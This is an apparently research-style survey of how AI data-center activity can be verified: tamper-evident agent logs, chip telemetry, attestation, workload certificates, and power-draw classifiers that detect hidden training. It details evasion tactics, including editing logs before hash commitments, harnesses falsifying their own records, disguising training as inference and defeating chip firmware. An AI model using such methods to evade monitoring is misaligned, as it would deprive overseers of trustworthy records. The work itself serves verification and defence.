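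When only one party writes a log, reading it carefully is not a reliable way to detect falsification. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 agent records, then asked AI models and people to flag tampering in these and in untouched records. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the untouched ones. Human annotators, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones.

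### What a hash chain protects

An obvious repair is to link the entries with hashes. Each entry *r*ᵢ gets a hash that also covers the previous hash: *h*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁). If someone changes the fifth entry, its hash no longer matches. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) notes that the chain alone catches only local edits, because someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every hash. To prevent this, the operator has to regularly give the latest hash to an outsider as a commitment.

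A secret key offers similar protection against people who don't have it. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the check on a keyed chain detected tampering in all 500 trials, which included deleted, reordered and forged entries. The simulated attacker did not have the key, but an AI company that kept the key on its own server could edit the log and compute valid codes for the new version.

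Much of the research on tamper-evident logs concerns intruders. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), a method by Schneier and Kelsey prevents an attacker from secretly altering entries that an untrusted machine made before the attacker compromised it. This is useful if the machine logged accurately until the break-in, but there may be no accurate entries to protect if the operator intended to cheat from the start.

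A hash chain also does not protect an entry from being falsified before it joins the chain. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a programming harness called aider, then made the harness falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a chained log for agents, states that completeness is not a goal, so the log protects events that reach the recorder but does not guarantee that every event gets there.

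If the company hands over a hash once a day, it has up to a day to edit the entries before committing to them. Its engineers could run the six-hour optimizer experiment overnight and delete its entries before the morning's commitment. Hourly commitments would leave less time for editing, although the harness could still write a false entry immediately. Even so, a commitment makes the operator settle on an account before it knows which entries the verifier will examine, and a false account may then conflict with other evidence.

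### Depth and independence

The rule of thumb that logs from lower layers are harder to falsify confuses depth, which is how far down the stack the recorder sits, with independence, which is how much control someone other than the operator has over the five points.

Logging at a lower layer protects the record from people who work above that layer. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) describes a "clandestine user" who seizes supervisory control of a machine and works below the level where the machine collects audit data. To make this harder, the company recommended a separate audit trail for each major component, preferably kept by a small computer attached to that component. An intruder would then have to subvert every component along the way.

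That advice assumes that the intruder controls only some of the components. The operator of an AI data center may administer all of them, and so could control every audit trail. Even if the record is a counter inside an accelerator, which is about as deep as a record can be, the operator can report a false number if its own software reads the counter. A lower layer is therefore more trustworthy only if the operator doesn't control how others read it.

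A record made near the top of the stack can also be independent of the AI company. If the company's agents call a model that another firm hosts, the host can keep its own record of the calls, which the company can't edit. In one set of runs by Dai and colleagues, the model provider's stored copies of the calls matched the researchers' own record byte for byte. The company could still avoid this record by using its own model for sensitive work.

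Dai and colleagues also tested a second record by running each harness inside a sandbox, a closed environment that kept its own ledger of the messages between harness and model and of the programs that ran. They compared this ledger with the harness's log to find omissions and fabricated entries. In a test whose rules were all fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered records. But the researchers controlled the sandbox. If the AI company ran it, the same engineers could falsify both records, so the result supports a second record only if the operator can't give orders to whoever keeps it.

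Zhao counts a record as independent if another team in the same firm runs the system that produces it. This standard is reasonable when only one agent or its developers are suspected, but too weak when the whole company might want to cheat.

A verifier's own device may not be independent either, because it sits in the operator's building. Cankaya proposes that the verifier continuously monitor who enters the data center, which devices they handle and how the verifier's equipment is cabled. Each side would also distrust any chip that its own country had not made. Disabling the verifier's device would reveal the tampering, because the regular commitments would stop arriving, so the operator would have to make the device produce plausible false ones.

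### When an imperfect log is enough

Few logs would pass the five-point test against a determined state, but a weaker log may deter an operator who fears exposure. Cryptographers traditionally designed protocols for two kinds of dishonest participant: semi-honest ones, which follow the rules but try to learn more than they should, and malicious ones, which may break the rules in any way. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, added the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. They had in mind companies and political actors for which the embarrassment of being caught would be too damaging.

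Their model measures protection by a deterrence factor ε, a number above 0 and no greater than 1. If an adversary's strategy could succeed in cheating with probability *p*, the honest parties catch it with probability at least ε × *p*. Accepting some risk of cheating makes protection much more efficient. In one of their protocols, one party prepares several scrambled copies of a computation, and the other opens and checks all but one before using the last. With three copies and a second security setting of three, ε is 1/2, and it rises to about 9/10 when both are ten.

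Cankaya applies the idea to AI agreements with a simple inequality. An operator has no incentive to cheat if

*d* × *C* > *G*,

where *d* is the probability of detection, *C* is the cost of getting caught and *G* is the expected gain. With a 10% chance of detection, the cost has to be more than ten times the gain. An operator who could alter a log but would probably leave traces therefore makes the log weaker without making it worthless.

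Repeated cheating raises *d*. Suppose the verifier examines a random 1% of recorded jobs and recognizes any violation it examines. It then has a 1% chance of catching a single forbidden job. For 100 forbidden jobs, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and for 300 it is about 95%. Sampling could therefore deter a research program that needs hundreds of experiments, but only if the jobs are recorded, because the verifier cannot select a job that has no entry.

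It also assumes that each violation carries a separate risk. Cankaya points out that an operator could rehearse an attack in secret on a copy of the verification equipment and wait to use it until it worked reliably. A method that falsifies the log once might then work 300 times. Recorders of different designs would help, since the operator would have to defeat all of them every time. Deterrence also fails if a government values the gain above any likely penalty, or doubts that anyone would impose one.

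### Faults that look like cheating

Deterrence works only if the verifier can recognize cheating. Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol accuse only parties that cheated, and they show why this is difficult. Suppose the rules tell a party to send a random bit and it always sends 1. An honest party would send 1 half the time, so the verifier can't tell from a single exchange whether the party cheated.

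Logs often lose records by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used programming harness, accepts only one tool call in each reply from the model. Dai and colleagues found that when a model sent several, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that when two programs wrote to the same ledger at once, 9.66% of the records silently disappeared. With eight programs, 31.32% did.

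False alarms are a problem too. Cankaya expects verification to involve screening millions of workloads a day. If a check wrongly flags one honest workload in 10,000, every million honest workloads will produce about 100 false alarms. Dai and colleagues checked 84 unaltered records without a false alarm, but that is too few to establish such a low error rate. Even if the true rate were 3.5%, 84 checks would produce no false alarms about one time in twenty.

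The agreement may soon collapse if the verifier treats every anomaly as a breach, but excusing them all would let the operator pass off cheating as a malfunction. For example, if the parties accept that faults leave 1% of GPU-hours unrecorded, the operator of a 100,000-GPU cluster could hide 875 optimizer experiments every two weeks. An operator might also keep its logging unreliable on purpose.

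Zhao suggests judging the missing record separately from the suspected violation. If a log disappears while the company is moving its storage, the auditor reports that the affected claim is undecidable and treats the loss as a record-keeping failure. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors may presume that refusal to cooperate indicates a violation, and that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a procedural breach. An agreement could similarly penalize gaps above a fixed size, whatever their cause, to give operators a reason to log reliably. It could also require further evidence before anyone is accused of forbidden research.

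Cankaya recommends testing the system to learn which false alarms are typical, then agreeing on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or malice. Investigators may not always reach one, because the records that would explain an anomaly may be missing. A second record with different weaknesses would help, because a software fault that erased six hours from a job scheduler's log would be unlikely to erase the same six hours from a separate power meter.

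## Logging on the accelerator itself

Every calculation in an AI experiment runs on an accelerator, so a recorder built into the chip could log the work directly, while devices outside the chip only provide traffic or power data from which to infer it. Baker and colleagues consider this the main advantage of logging on the chip. But the operator normally controls both the chip and the software that reads it.

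### What current chips record

| Record | On current Nvidia data-center chips | What would need new firmware or silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Activity counters | Utilization, memory use, power, temperature, clock speeds and traffic to the host | Readings that the operator's software cannot alter |
| Kernels launched | Visible to the driver and profiling tools on the host | A continuous log that the chip itself keeps |
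| Memory contents | Software on the host can copy them | Copies or hashes that firmware takes at unpredictable times |
| Firmware at boot | Signed hashes, on the H100 and later chips | Proof that the approved firmware kept running afterwards |

The counters are the easiest to collect. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings, taken once a second, that Nvidia has offered on every GPU since its Pascal generation. Reading them doesn't measurably slow the chip. Six hours of readings from the 64 chips in the optimizer experiment would come to about 12 million numbers.

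Recording more detail slows the work much more. Nsight Compute, an Nvidia tool for finding faults in programs, can report what each kernel did, but Rahman and Tajdari put its overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%. At that overhead, the six-hour experiment would take between 78 and 324 hours. A verifier who wants a record of kernels would have to sample occasionally or wait for a more efficient recorder.

### Protecting the read path

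The nine readings pass from the chip through Nvidia's driver and management library to the program that requests them. An administrator could replace the library with a version that returns invented figures. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, software with enough privileges on the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and even the H100 has no sealed log.

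This matters less if the suspect is a cloud customer. Rahman and Tajdari assume that such a customer controls only its own programs, so the cloud provider can still read the true values. If the suspect runs the hardware, they argue that the chips need three protections:

- a path from the counters to the monitoring program that the operator can't tamper with
- a signature on each reading from a key in the hardware, with the same safeguard against replay as in attestation
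- secure boot, which lets only approved software start, so that the operator can't substitute a more lenient monitoring program

These protections cover the collecting software, the path and the signing key, which are three of the five points where an operator could falsify a log. Regular commitments would protect the fourth, the store. The fifth, the source, remains vulnerable because the operator still decides what the chips do. The operator could disguise a workload by lowering the chips' clock speed or mixing training with other calculations, and the chips would still sign accurate readings. Classifiers can detect many of these disguised workloads, but not all.

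An outside instrument can check some readings. Rahman and Tajdari compared a GPU's reported power draw with smart-plug measurements for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. A power meter would help expose an invented power figure, but it couldn't show that the operator had falsified the memory-use figure.

Ansari compares three ways to build a more trustworthy meter into the hardware. The cheapest reuses the existing counters, and Ansari judges it the weakest against a determined adversary. The second scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and it disables part of the chip's logic when the allowance runs out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add at most 0.5% to the 80 billion transistors on an H100. The third puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure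 with the AI chip, where it monitors all instructions and data going in and out. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but a single fault could defeat it, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

Ansari suggests reusing the existing counters for domestic rules with cooperative providers and developing the enclosed processor for cases that need more assurance. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the new features. If work began in December 2026, the features would therefore come into wide use between 2032 and 2034. The Hardware AI Governance Lab at Oxford expected to release its first design profile for such hardware in late 2026, with proof-of-concept systems to follow.

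### Snapshots of model weights

A perfect count of operations would show how much a chip computed but not which model it was training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that the chip also record the model. At random moments, the firmware would briefly freeze the chip, copy the part of the model's weights in its memory to the operator's storage, and compute a hash of the copy. The chip would either keep the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusts. The moments must be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.

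The verifier would later require the operator to explain each hash by producing the copied weights and a transcript of the training run that led to them, including the data in order, the settings, the random seed and a series of saved models. The verifier would rerun a few segments, ideally without seeing the operator's secrets, and check that each one led to approximately the next saved model. In the optimizer experiment, the transcript would have to include the agents' new optimizer, since AdamW would produce different weights. Explaining a single hash from the bottom of the stack could therefore require the operator to disclose details that normally exist only higher up.

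Shavit intended the scheme for large training runs and calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. Suppose the operator has 100,000 H100s and each saves a snapshot every ten days on average. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^26 operations within a month of its end, inspectors would need to check about 60 chips a year. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about 400 times smaller, they would need to check about 24,000.

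The optimizer experiment would leave only one or two snapshots among the 100,000 chips, so the 60 inspections would have about a 0.1% chance of finding one. If the chips sent their hashes to a server instead, the verifier would have about an 80% chance of receiving at least one from the experiment. But the verifier would then have to investigate roughly 10,000 hashes a day from the whole cluster.

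Shavit left several problems open. Different programs store weights in different parts of memory, so the firmware needs a way to locate them. It also has to distinguish AI training from other workloads, such as climate models, that can run on the same chips. Hardware noise makes exact reruns difficult, and researchers had already found ways to forge the transcripts used in similar earlier schemes. Shavit suggested exempting some chips until better methods existed, which would leave the operator with unmonitored chips.

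### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues address the problem of locating the weights by making the operator declare where they are. Their design assumes that both the accelerators and the servers' main processors have secure boot, and that tampering with it leaves visible traces. The approved system software, meaning the firmware and operating system, then handles each workload as follows:

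1. **Declaration.** When the operator loads a workload, it states whether the work is training or inference and which memory locations or data packets hold the weights, the training data and the users' data.
2. **Check of the declaration.** The system software compares the statement with the code and the data in use. During training, for example, chips regularly combine their results to update the weights, so data that never takes part in this exchange is probably not the weights.
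3. **Check of the rule.** The software tests whether the model, data and code have the required properties, such as a passing score on a safety test.
4. **Check for missing certificates.** The verifier makes sure that the operator has handed over a certificate for every large workload.

In the second and third steps, the software could instead sign a log of the data, which the verifier would test later on protected hardware. Either way, the result is a certificate that links a model or its output to particular code and data. For the optimizer experiment, the certificate could identify the training script even if the operator had given the script a misleading name.

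Baker and colleagues offer several options for the last step. The chip could count its certificates in storage that only the system software can change. If the chip has counted 5,000 certificates and the operator submits 4,998, the verifier can tell that two are missing, however small the jobs were. Alternatively, the certificates could state how much computing each job used, and the verifier could compare the sum with the cluster's total. A missing 384 GPU-hours would be hard to notice that way. A stricter option would limit what a chip can do until the verifier confirms it has received the latest certificates.

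Checking the declaration is still an unsolved problem. An operator could disguise forbidden weights as ordinary output, or generate training data inside the cluster so that it never appears as an input. Software would have to recognize both tricks in code written to hide them. An operator could also connect approved chips to altered ones that keep no records. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip check its neighbors' credentials before working with them.

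### Confidential computing as a starting point

One reply to these difficulties is that data centers already have much of the necessary hardware. Confidential computing is a set of features that protects a customer's data during use and attests to the software that handles it. Nvidia introduced it on GPUs with the H100. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how it works from patents, driver code and experiments. The H100's attestation report contains 64 signed hashes of components such as firmware, and the key that signs it depends on a secret in the silicon and on the firmware. If Nvidia added a logging function to the firmware, a similar report could show that the function was present at boot.

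The protection has improved since the H100. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 encrypts neither its main memory nor its links to other GPUs, while the later B100 encrypts both. Nvidia has added a mode for servers with eight H100s or H200s that attests to the GPUs and the four switches connecting them. On the newer Blackwell systems described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a GPU releases its encryption keys only after attestation succeeds. Baker and colleagues point out that sustained effort has made some consumer devices much harder to break into. Publicly known methods for bypassing an iPhone's secure boot now work only if its software is several years out of date.

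Hardening the existing features would not be enough, however, because Nvidia designed them for a customer who distrusts the cloud provider. Gu and colleagues explain that the customer's virtual machine can fully configure the GPU. In an AI company's own data center, the suspected party controls that virtual machine. A verifier would need logging code that the virtual machine can't switch off.

Confidential computing also conflicts with metering. Nvidia disables all performance counters in the fully protected mode because an attacker could use them to infer a customer's secrets. The mode is optional, and switching it on or off takes effect at the next reset, so a valid report doesn't prove that the chip was running the same firmware a day later. Baker and colleagues suggest a permanent counter of the clock cycles the chip runs without approved firmware.

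Physical attacks are harder to prevent. Nvidia's protections don't cover an attacker who opens the chip's package to probe the connections inside. An operator may own the chips for years and can practice on spares. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* cites a practical, low-cost attack on Nvidia's confidential computing. Firmware updates can repair some flaws, but not those in the circuits or in permanent boot code. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

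Random inspections could partly make up for this weakness, since Shavit expects most physical attacks to damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide. Hardened confidential computing therefore looks like a reasonable basis for auditing a company that has a lot to lose from being caught. It would be much less convincing between rival states, and inspections would not show whether the chip was already compromised when it left the factory.

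### Distrust of the chip's suppliers

Attestation requires a lot of trust in the manufacturer. In the process that Gu and colleagues describe, Nvidia's certificates establish the chip's identity, Nvidia signs the firmware, and Nvidia's online services supply the approved hashes and the list of revoked certificates. If the manufacturer secretly worked with the operator, it could approve firmware that skipped selected workloads, and every signature would still be valid. The operator, in turn, may fear that a foreign supplier has hidden a way to spy on its models or disable its chips.

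Publishing the firmware would remove only part of the doubt, because altered circuits could make the chip behave differently from what the code specifies. According to Baker and colleagues, a verifier would have to establish that the chip matches its published design and that the design contains no backdoor. To check the match, inspectors would take a random sample of chips, strip them layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuits. A modern chip can have 100 layers, and the procedure destroys it. Comparing the images with the design is an open research problem.

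The verifier would also need to remove the manufacturer's usual power to sign updates, and to test whether the chip runs at its advertised speed. If a chip were secretly 20% faster than its specification, for example, an operator could do 20% more work than it declared without leaving any hours unaccounted for.

In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) survey the possible attacks on chips from design through fabrication, and the defenses against them. They find that no single technique gives sufficient protection, and recommend combining several and reserving the most thorough checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. Neutral third-party authorities could carry out the checks, using data-sharing methods that protect the manufacturers' secrets.

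Other researchers try to avoid trusting the chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* tests puzzles that a GPU can solve in time only if enough of its processing power or memory is free. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy with other work but doesn't identify that work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing traffic into and out of the data center with equipment that both sides can observe.

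### Facts that never reach the chip

Even a chip with perfect firmware and a trusted manufacturer would lack some of the facts needed to enforce a research rule. In the optimizer experiment, the 64 chips receive kernels, weights and training data, but the calculation doesn't require the experiment's name, who requested it or why. A certificate could prove that a particular training script ran, but the same script could be used for a banned research project, a student exercise or a test of new servers.

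The chips that run the agents' own model also receive the agents' instructions, as numbers that stand for tokens, so firmware programmed to locate those numbers could in principle save the text. The inference gateway can record the same text far more easily.

The operator could attach a name, a requester and a purpose to each workload, and the firmware could include them in the signed certificate. As with a commitment, the operator could not change these labels later, but they could still be false, so the verifier would need records from elsewhere to check them.

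## Inferring the type of work from chip telemetry and power draw

A chip's power draw may reveal that it is training a model even if the operator labels the workload "inference". Training includes steps that inference lacks, and these change how much current the chip draws, how it uses its memory and how its load varies from moment to moment. Researchers have tested whether software can recognize training from these signs, using data from either the chip's own counters or a sensor that an outsider clamps to its power cable.

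### What happens in a training step

In a forward pass, data flows through a model's layers to produce predictions. Inference consists only of forward passes. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once (prefill), then generates the answer one token at a time (decode).

Training adds a backward pass and an optimizer update to the forward pass. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the layers and calculates how each weight should change to improve the predictions. The optimizer update applies those changes. The backward pass needs about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as many operations per token as the forward pass alone. Rahman and Tajdari think no disguise can remove this constraint. An operator can spread the extra energy use over a longer period or train less, but can't update the weights without using that energy.

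The optimizer update needs few operations but moves a lot of data, because the chip must read and rewrite the weights and the optimizer's records, such as AdamW's two running averages. Memory speed limits this phase, and the chip draws less current. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) report in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that this dip is the most recognizable part of a training step. They found that almost all of the variation in current is below 20 kilohertz, and that the phases differ most clearly below 200 hertz.

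Average readings are not enough to separate training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations that involved no training on an H100 and measured their arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory. In 101 of them (35%), it fell within the range for training, and some forms of prefill matched training almost exactly. A classifier therefore has to use changes in the readings over time.

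### Classifying the chip's own counters

According to Ansari, earlier classifiers had identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to hide it. Rahman and Tajdari ran 162 workloads on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, for a total of 1,404 runs and about 117 GPU-hours. Training accounted for 867 of the runs, including 421 that were disguised, and inference for 352. The other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips.

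The researchers divided the nine measurements, each recorded once a second, into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each window, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, a program that combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees, then labeled each window as training or not. It labeled 98.2% of all windows correctly, identifying 98.9% of the training windows and mislabeling 3.06% of the others as training. Five-second windows worked almost as well.

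The classifier also worked on hardware it had not been trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight of nine GPU models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy was above 99% whichever model they left out. Classifiers trained on data from a single consumer card did much worse, and were often wrong more than half the time on data-center chips.

To test the classifier against an operator who hides training, Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. They ended with 20 families of disguise, which slowed the training down, mixed it with permitted work or imitated other programs. They then left each family out of the classifier's training data in turn, to estimate how it would handle a new disguise.

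The classifier's mean detection rate was 95.2% across the 18 families of disguises designed without studying its internals. Including two "white-box" families, designed with knowledge of those internals, lowered the mean to 92.2%. The classifier detected one white-box family 87% of the time and the other 43%. After training on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

The lowest figures probably matter more than the means, because an operator can choose whichever disguise works best. Even without the white-box families, the lowest figure was 59%. But the classifier caught at least 99.6% of the disguised training that ran on several GPUs, partly because the chips have to exchange results in recognizable patterns. The optimizer experiment would produce such patterns too, since it uses 64 GPUs, but Rahman and Tajdari tested no more than eight GPUs in one server. They also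 tested only Nvidia chips and didn't try disguises that use custom low-level code.

These results depend on accurate readings, which today's chips can't guarantee. Rahman and Tajdari also measured the computer's total power draw with a smart plug, which gave another clue because some disguises kept the CPU unusually busy. The computer then drew 180 to 230 watts more than the GPU reported, compared with 68 to 80 watts more during ordinary AI and scientific work. The GPU's counters could not record that difference.

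### Measuring the current from outside

Gargiulo and Kulp measured power draw with a current probe around the cable of one H200, without using counters. The probe took ten million samples a second in five-second recordings. Their 930 ordinary recordings cover 17 open-weight language models, each during inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads. A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including for language models absent from its training data.

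They then recorded 680 examples of training disguised as inference, using four strategies. As Rahman and Tajdari had done, they tested the detector on each strategy after training it on the others. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training under three of the strategies, but only 48–88% under the hardest one. They then added a rule that searches recordings labeled "inference" for the dip of an optimizer update, which raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98%. They had set the rule so that it flagged none of their ordinary inference or non-AI recordings, but it produced some extra false alarms when they calibrated it on some of the recordings and tested it on the rest.

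The disguises reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%, so the six-hour optimizer experiment would take between 8 and 20 hours. A company might accept that delay to hide one experiment on 64 chips, but the same proportional slowdown would be very expensive for a training run that occupies most of a data center for months. The slowdown therefore does more to discourage companies from evading a limit on large training runs than from evading a ban on small experiments.

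The language models in Gargiulo and Kulp's "inference" recordings processed prompts but never generated text. Generating text (decode) usually depends on memory speed, as the optimizer update does, so it may be harder to tell apart from training. Gargiulo and Kulp also used only one chip, so we don't know whether their detector would work on others.

### Learning only the permitted work

Both classifiers learn from examples of training, so they may miss training that is disguised in a way nobody anticipated. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tested a monitor that learns only what the operator's declared work looks like and flags everything else. The declared work in this test was prefill, decode and idling on one H200, with a small model of 168 million parameters.

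On the test day, Kimpson ran declared inference and repeatedly switched to training for five seconds to four minutes at a time. The monitor detected all 188 scored training episodes, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in the 8.8 hours when only the declared work was running. The declared work included decode, a kind of inference that Gargiulo and Kulp had left out.

The method depends on a clean reference recording of the permitted work. If the recording leaves something out, the monitor is likely to fail obviously. When idling was missing, for example, the monitor signaled an alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. A recording contaminated with training is more dangerous, because the monitor can then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on honest work. A verifier can test the monitor by running some training openly, but Kimpson found that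 this did not expose every kind of contamination. The verifier would therefore need to be sure of what the chips were running during the recording.

This approach seems best suited to a data center that runs a few approved models for months. A research company changes its models and software constantly, and each change could require a new recording. Kimpson didn't test the approach against an operator who adjusts a disguise until it defeats the monitor.

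### How many alarms would be false

In April 2026, Ansari knew of no published false-positive rate for detecting training from power draw. The newer experiments make it possible to estimate how a classifier would perform across a data center.

Suppose a rule forbids all training, and an operator with 10,000 GPUs obeys it. If Rahman and Tajdari's classifier judges each GPU once, a false-positive rate of 3.06% gives 10,000 × 0.0306 = 306 alarms, all of them false. If some GPUs are training, the probability that an alarm is correct is

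*P* = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *b* is the share of GPUs that are training, *d* is the detection rate of 98.9% and *f* is the false-positive rate.

| GPUs training, out of 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 306 | 0% |
| 64, as in the optimizer experiment | 63 | 304 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 5,000 | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |

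In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97.4% of the alarms were correct, but 62% of the runs were training. In a data center where training is rare, most alarms from an equally good classifier would be false.

Under continuous monitoring, each GPU produces 2,880 windows of 30 seconds a day. At a false-positive rate of 3.06% per window, 10,000 GPUs running only permitted programs would produce about 880,000 false flags a day. The verifier could choose to respond only to repeated flags. If the errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.0306³, or about 0.003%. But they are probably not independent, because a permitted program that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next.

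Kimpson's monitor already requires three flagged windows out of five before it raises an alarm. One alarm in 8.8 hours would still amount to about 1,100 an hour across 10,000 GPUs. That estimate rests on a single alarm, so the true rate could be several times higher or far lower.

The verifier can also raise the classifier's threshold, which reduces false alarms but misses more training. Combining flags over time and across chips may work better. If the 43% detection rate for the hardest white-box disguise applied separately to every window, a six-hour run on one GPU would produce about 310 flags, compared with 22 for an average honest workload. The pattern would be even clearer if all 64 chips assigned to one job were flagged together. To use these patterns, the verifier needs a record of which chips were working on the same job. It also needs a quick way to check an alarm before a full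 investigation starts, such as comparing the declared program with its hash.

### Idle chips and hidden computation

Timed tests of whether a chip is busy could expose an operator who records a forbidden job as idle time.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* describes a test in which the tester fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments, the tester sends a new random number and asks the chip for a hash that depends on both the number and the data. The answer takes more than 350 milliseconds longer if someone has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for other work than if the chip still holds it. In one trial, a model with 72 billion parameters did not fit beside the test data and caused a visible delay.

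The memory test uses little power but occupies most of the chip's memory, so it suits chips that are supposed to be idle better than chips doing permitted work. The paper's processor puzzles slow down legitimate workloads. The researchers ran all the tests beside language-model inference, didn't try to distinguish inference from training, and reported no false-positive or false-negative rates.

Power draw is also a poor measure of how much computation took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements from A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a perfect power meter could rule out. They found that power draw alone sets only a weak limit on hidden work. The energy per operation varies with conditions the operator controls, so the same total energy could represent very different amounts of work. The limit becomes much tighter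 if the verifier can rerun the declared work under the same conditions.

A sensor could therefore be good at recognizing training but unable to measure the size of a training run. Enforcing a rule with a limit of 10^24 operations would require a trustworthy count from another source.

### Identifying the model's architecture

Other researchers have tried to identify which model is running. A model's architecture is the number, type and size of its layers, and each type of layer puts a different load on the chip.

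Most of this work comes from security researchers who study how someone might steal a neural network's design. In 2022, Maia, Xiao and colleagues placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimeters of a GPU's power cable (*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*). Their software identified the type of operation with 96.8% accuracy and recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks. Heavy use of the GPU by other programs blurred the signal.

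In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) worked from farther away by recording the radio waves that a GPU emits. With an antenna small enough for a backpack, they identified layers with 97.6% accuracy and settings such as layer size with 94.0% accuracy. The method worked from up to six meters away, and also through walls. They tested it on five consumer GPUs, using 260 networks that were not in the training data. When they trained the software on one generation of GPU and tested it on another, it identified only about 70% of layers correctly. They examined only inference on single GPUs, whereas the largest language models need several.

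*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of checking that a cloud company serves a model of the size it claims. The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes tests of claims 25% above or below a model's real size. Rahman and Tajdari report that the method identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy from 24 detailed counters. The method reads these counters with Nsight Compute, which slows the chip too much for continuous monitoring.

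A verifier with a list of approved models could use such methods to notice that an operator had swapped in a model with a different design. A retrained copy of an approved model would be much harder to notice because it has the same layers and differs only in its weights. The optimizer experiment has a similar problem because its two runs differ only in the optimizer, which none of these studies tried to identify.

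The operator might also object to the sensor because a probe that can reveal a model's architecture could help a rival company or state copy the design. Taking fewer samples may not prevent this. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector still reached about 95% accuracy when they reduced the rate to 38,000 samples a second, but Xiao and colleagues recovered architectures from a radio signal reduced to 10,000 samples a second. The parties would probably need to agree that the raw recordings stay in a sealed device and that only the classifier's result leaves the building.

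### Training is not the same as research

Even a classifier that perfectly distinguished training from inference would identify AI research poorly, because much AI research involves no weight updates and some training is unrelated to advancing AI. The table shows the physical type of several activities, such as training or inference, and whether each counts as capabilities research under the broad definition that Dean and Larsen use.

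| Activity | Physical type | Capabilities research? |
|---|---|---|
| Two training runs that test a new optimizer | Training | Yes |
| Agents' calls to a model to plan that test | Inference | Yes |
| Generating training data with a model | Inference | Yes |
| Evaluating an experimental model | Inference | Usually |
| Answering customers | Inference | No, unless the company later trains on the conversations |
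| Adapting an older model for a customer | Training | Probably not |
| Training a classifier that blocks misuse | Training | No |

Reinforcement learning involves both inference and training. A model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training software changes the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The attempts, called rollouts, are inference. A company can generate them on one group of chips and update the weights on another. Kimpson counts a window as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer update, so chips that only generate rollouts are not training by this definition, although their work is essential to producing a more capable model. A rule that limits the size of training runs would have to state whether rollouts count.

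Suppose a company has 10,000 GPUs. It uses 1,000 to train experimental models, 500 to adapt models for customers, 3,000 for research agents, rollouts and data generation, and 5,500 to answer customers. A perfect classifier would label 15% of the chips as training, although 40% were being used for research. If the company then moved another 1,000 chips from customer service to research agents, the research share would rise to 50%, but the classifier's training figure would still be 15%.

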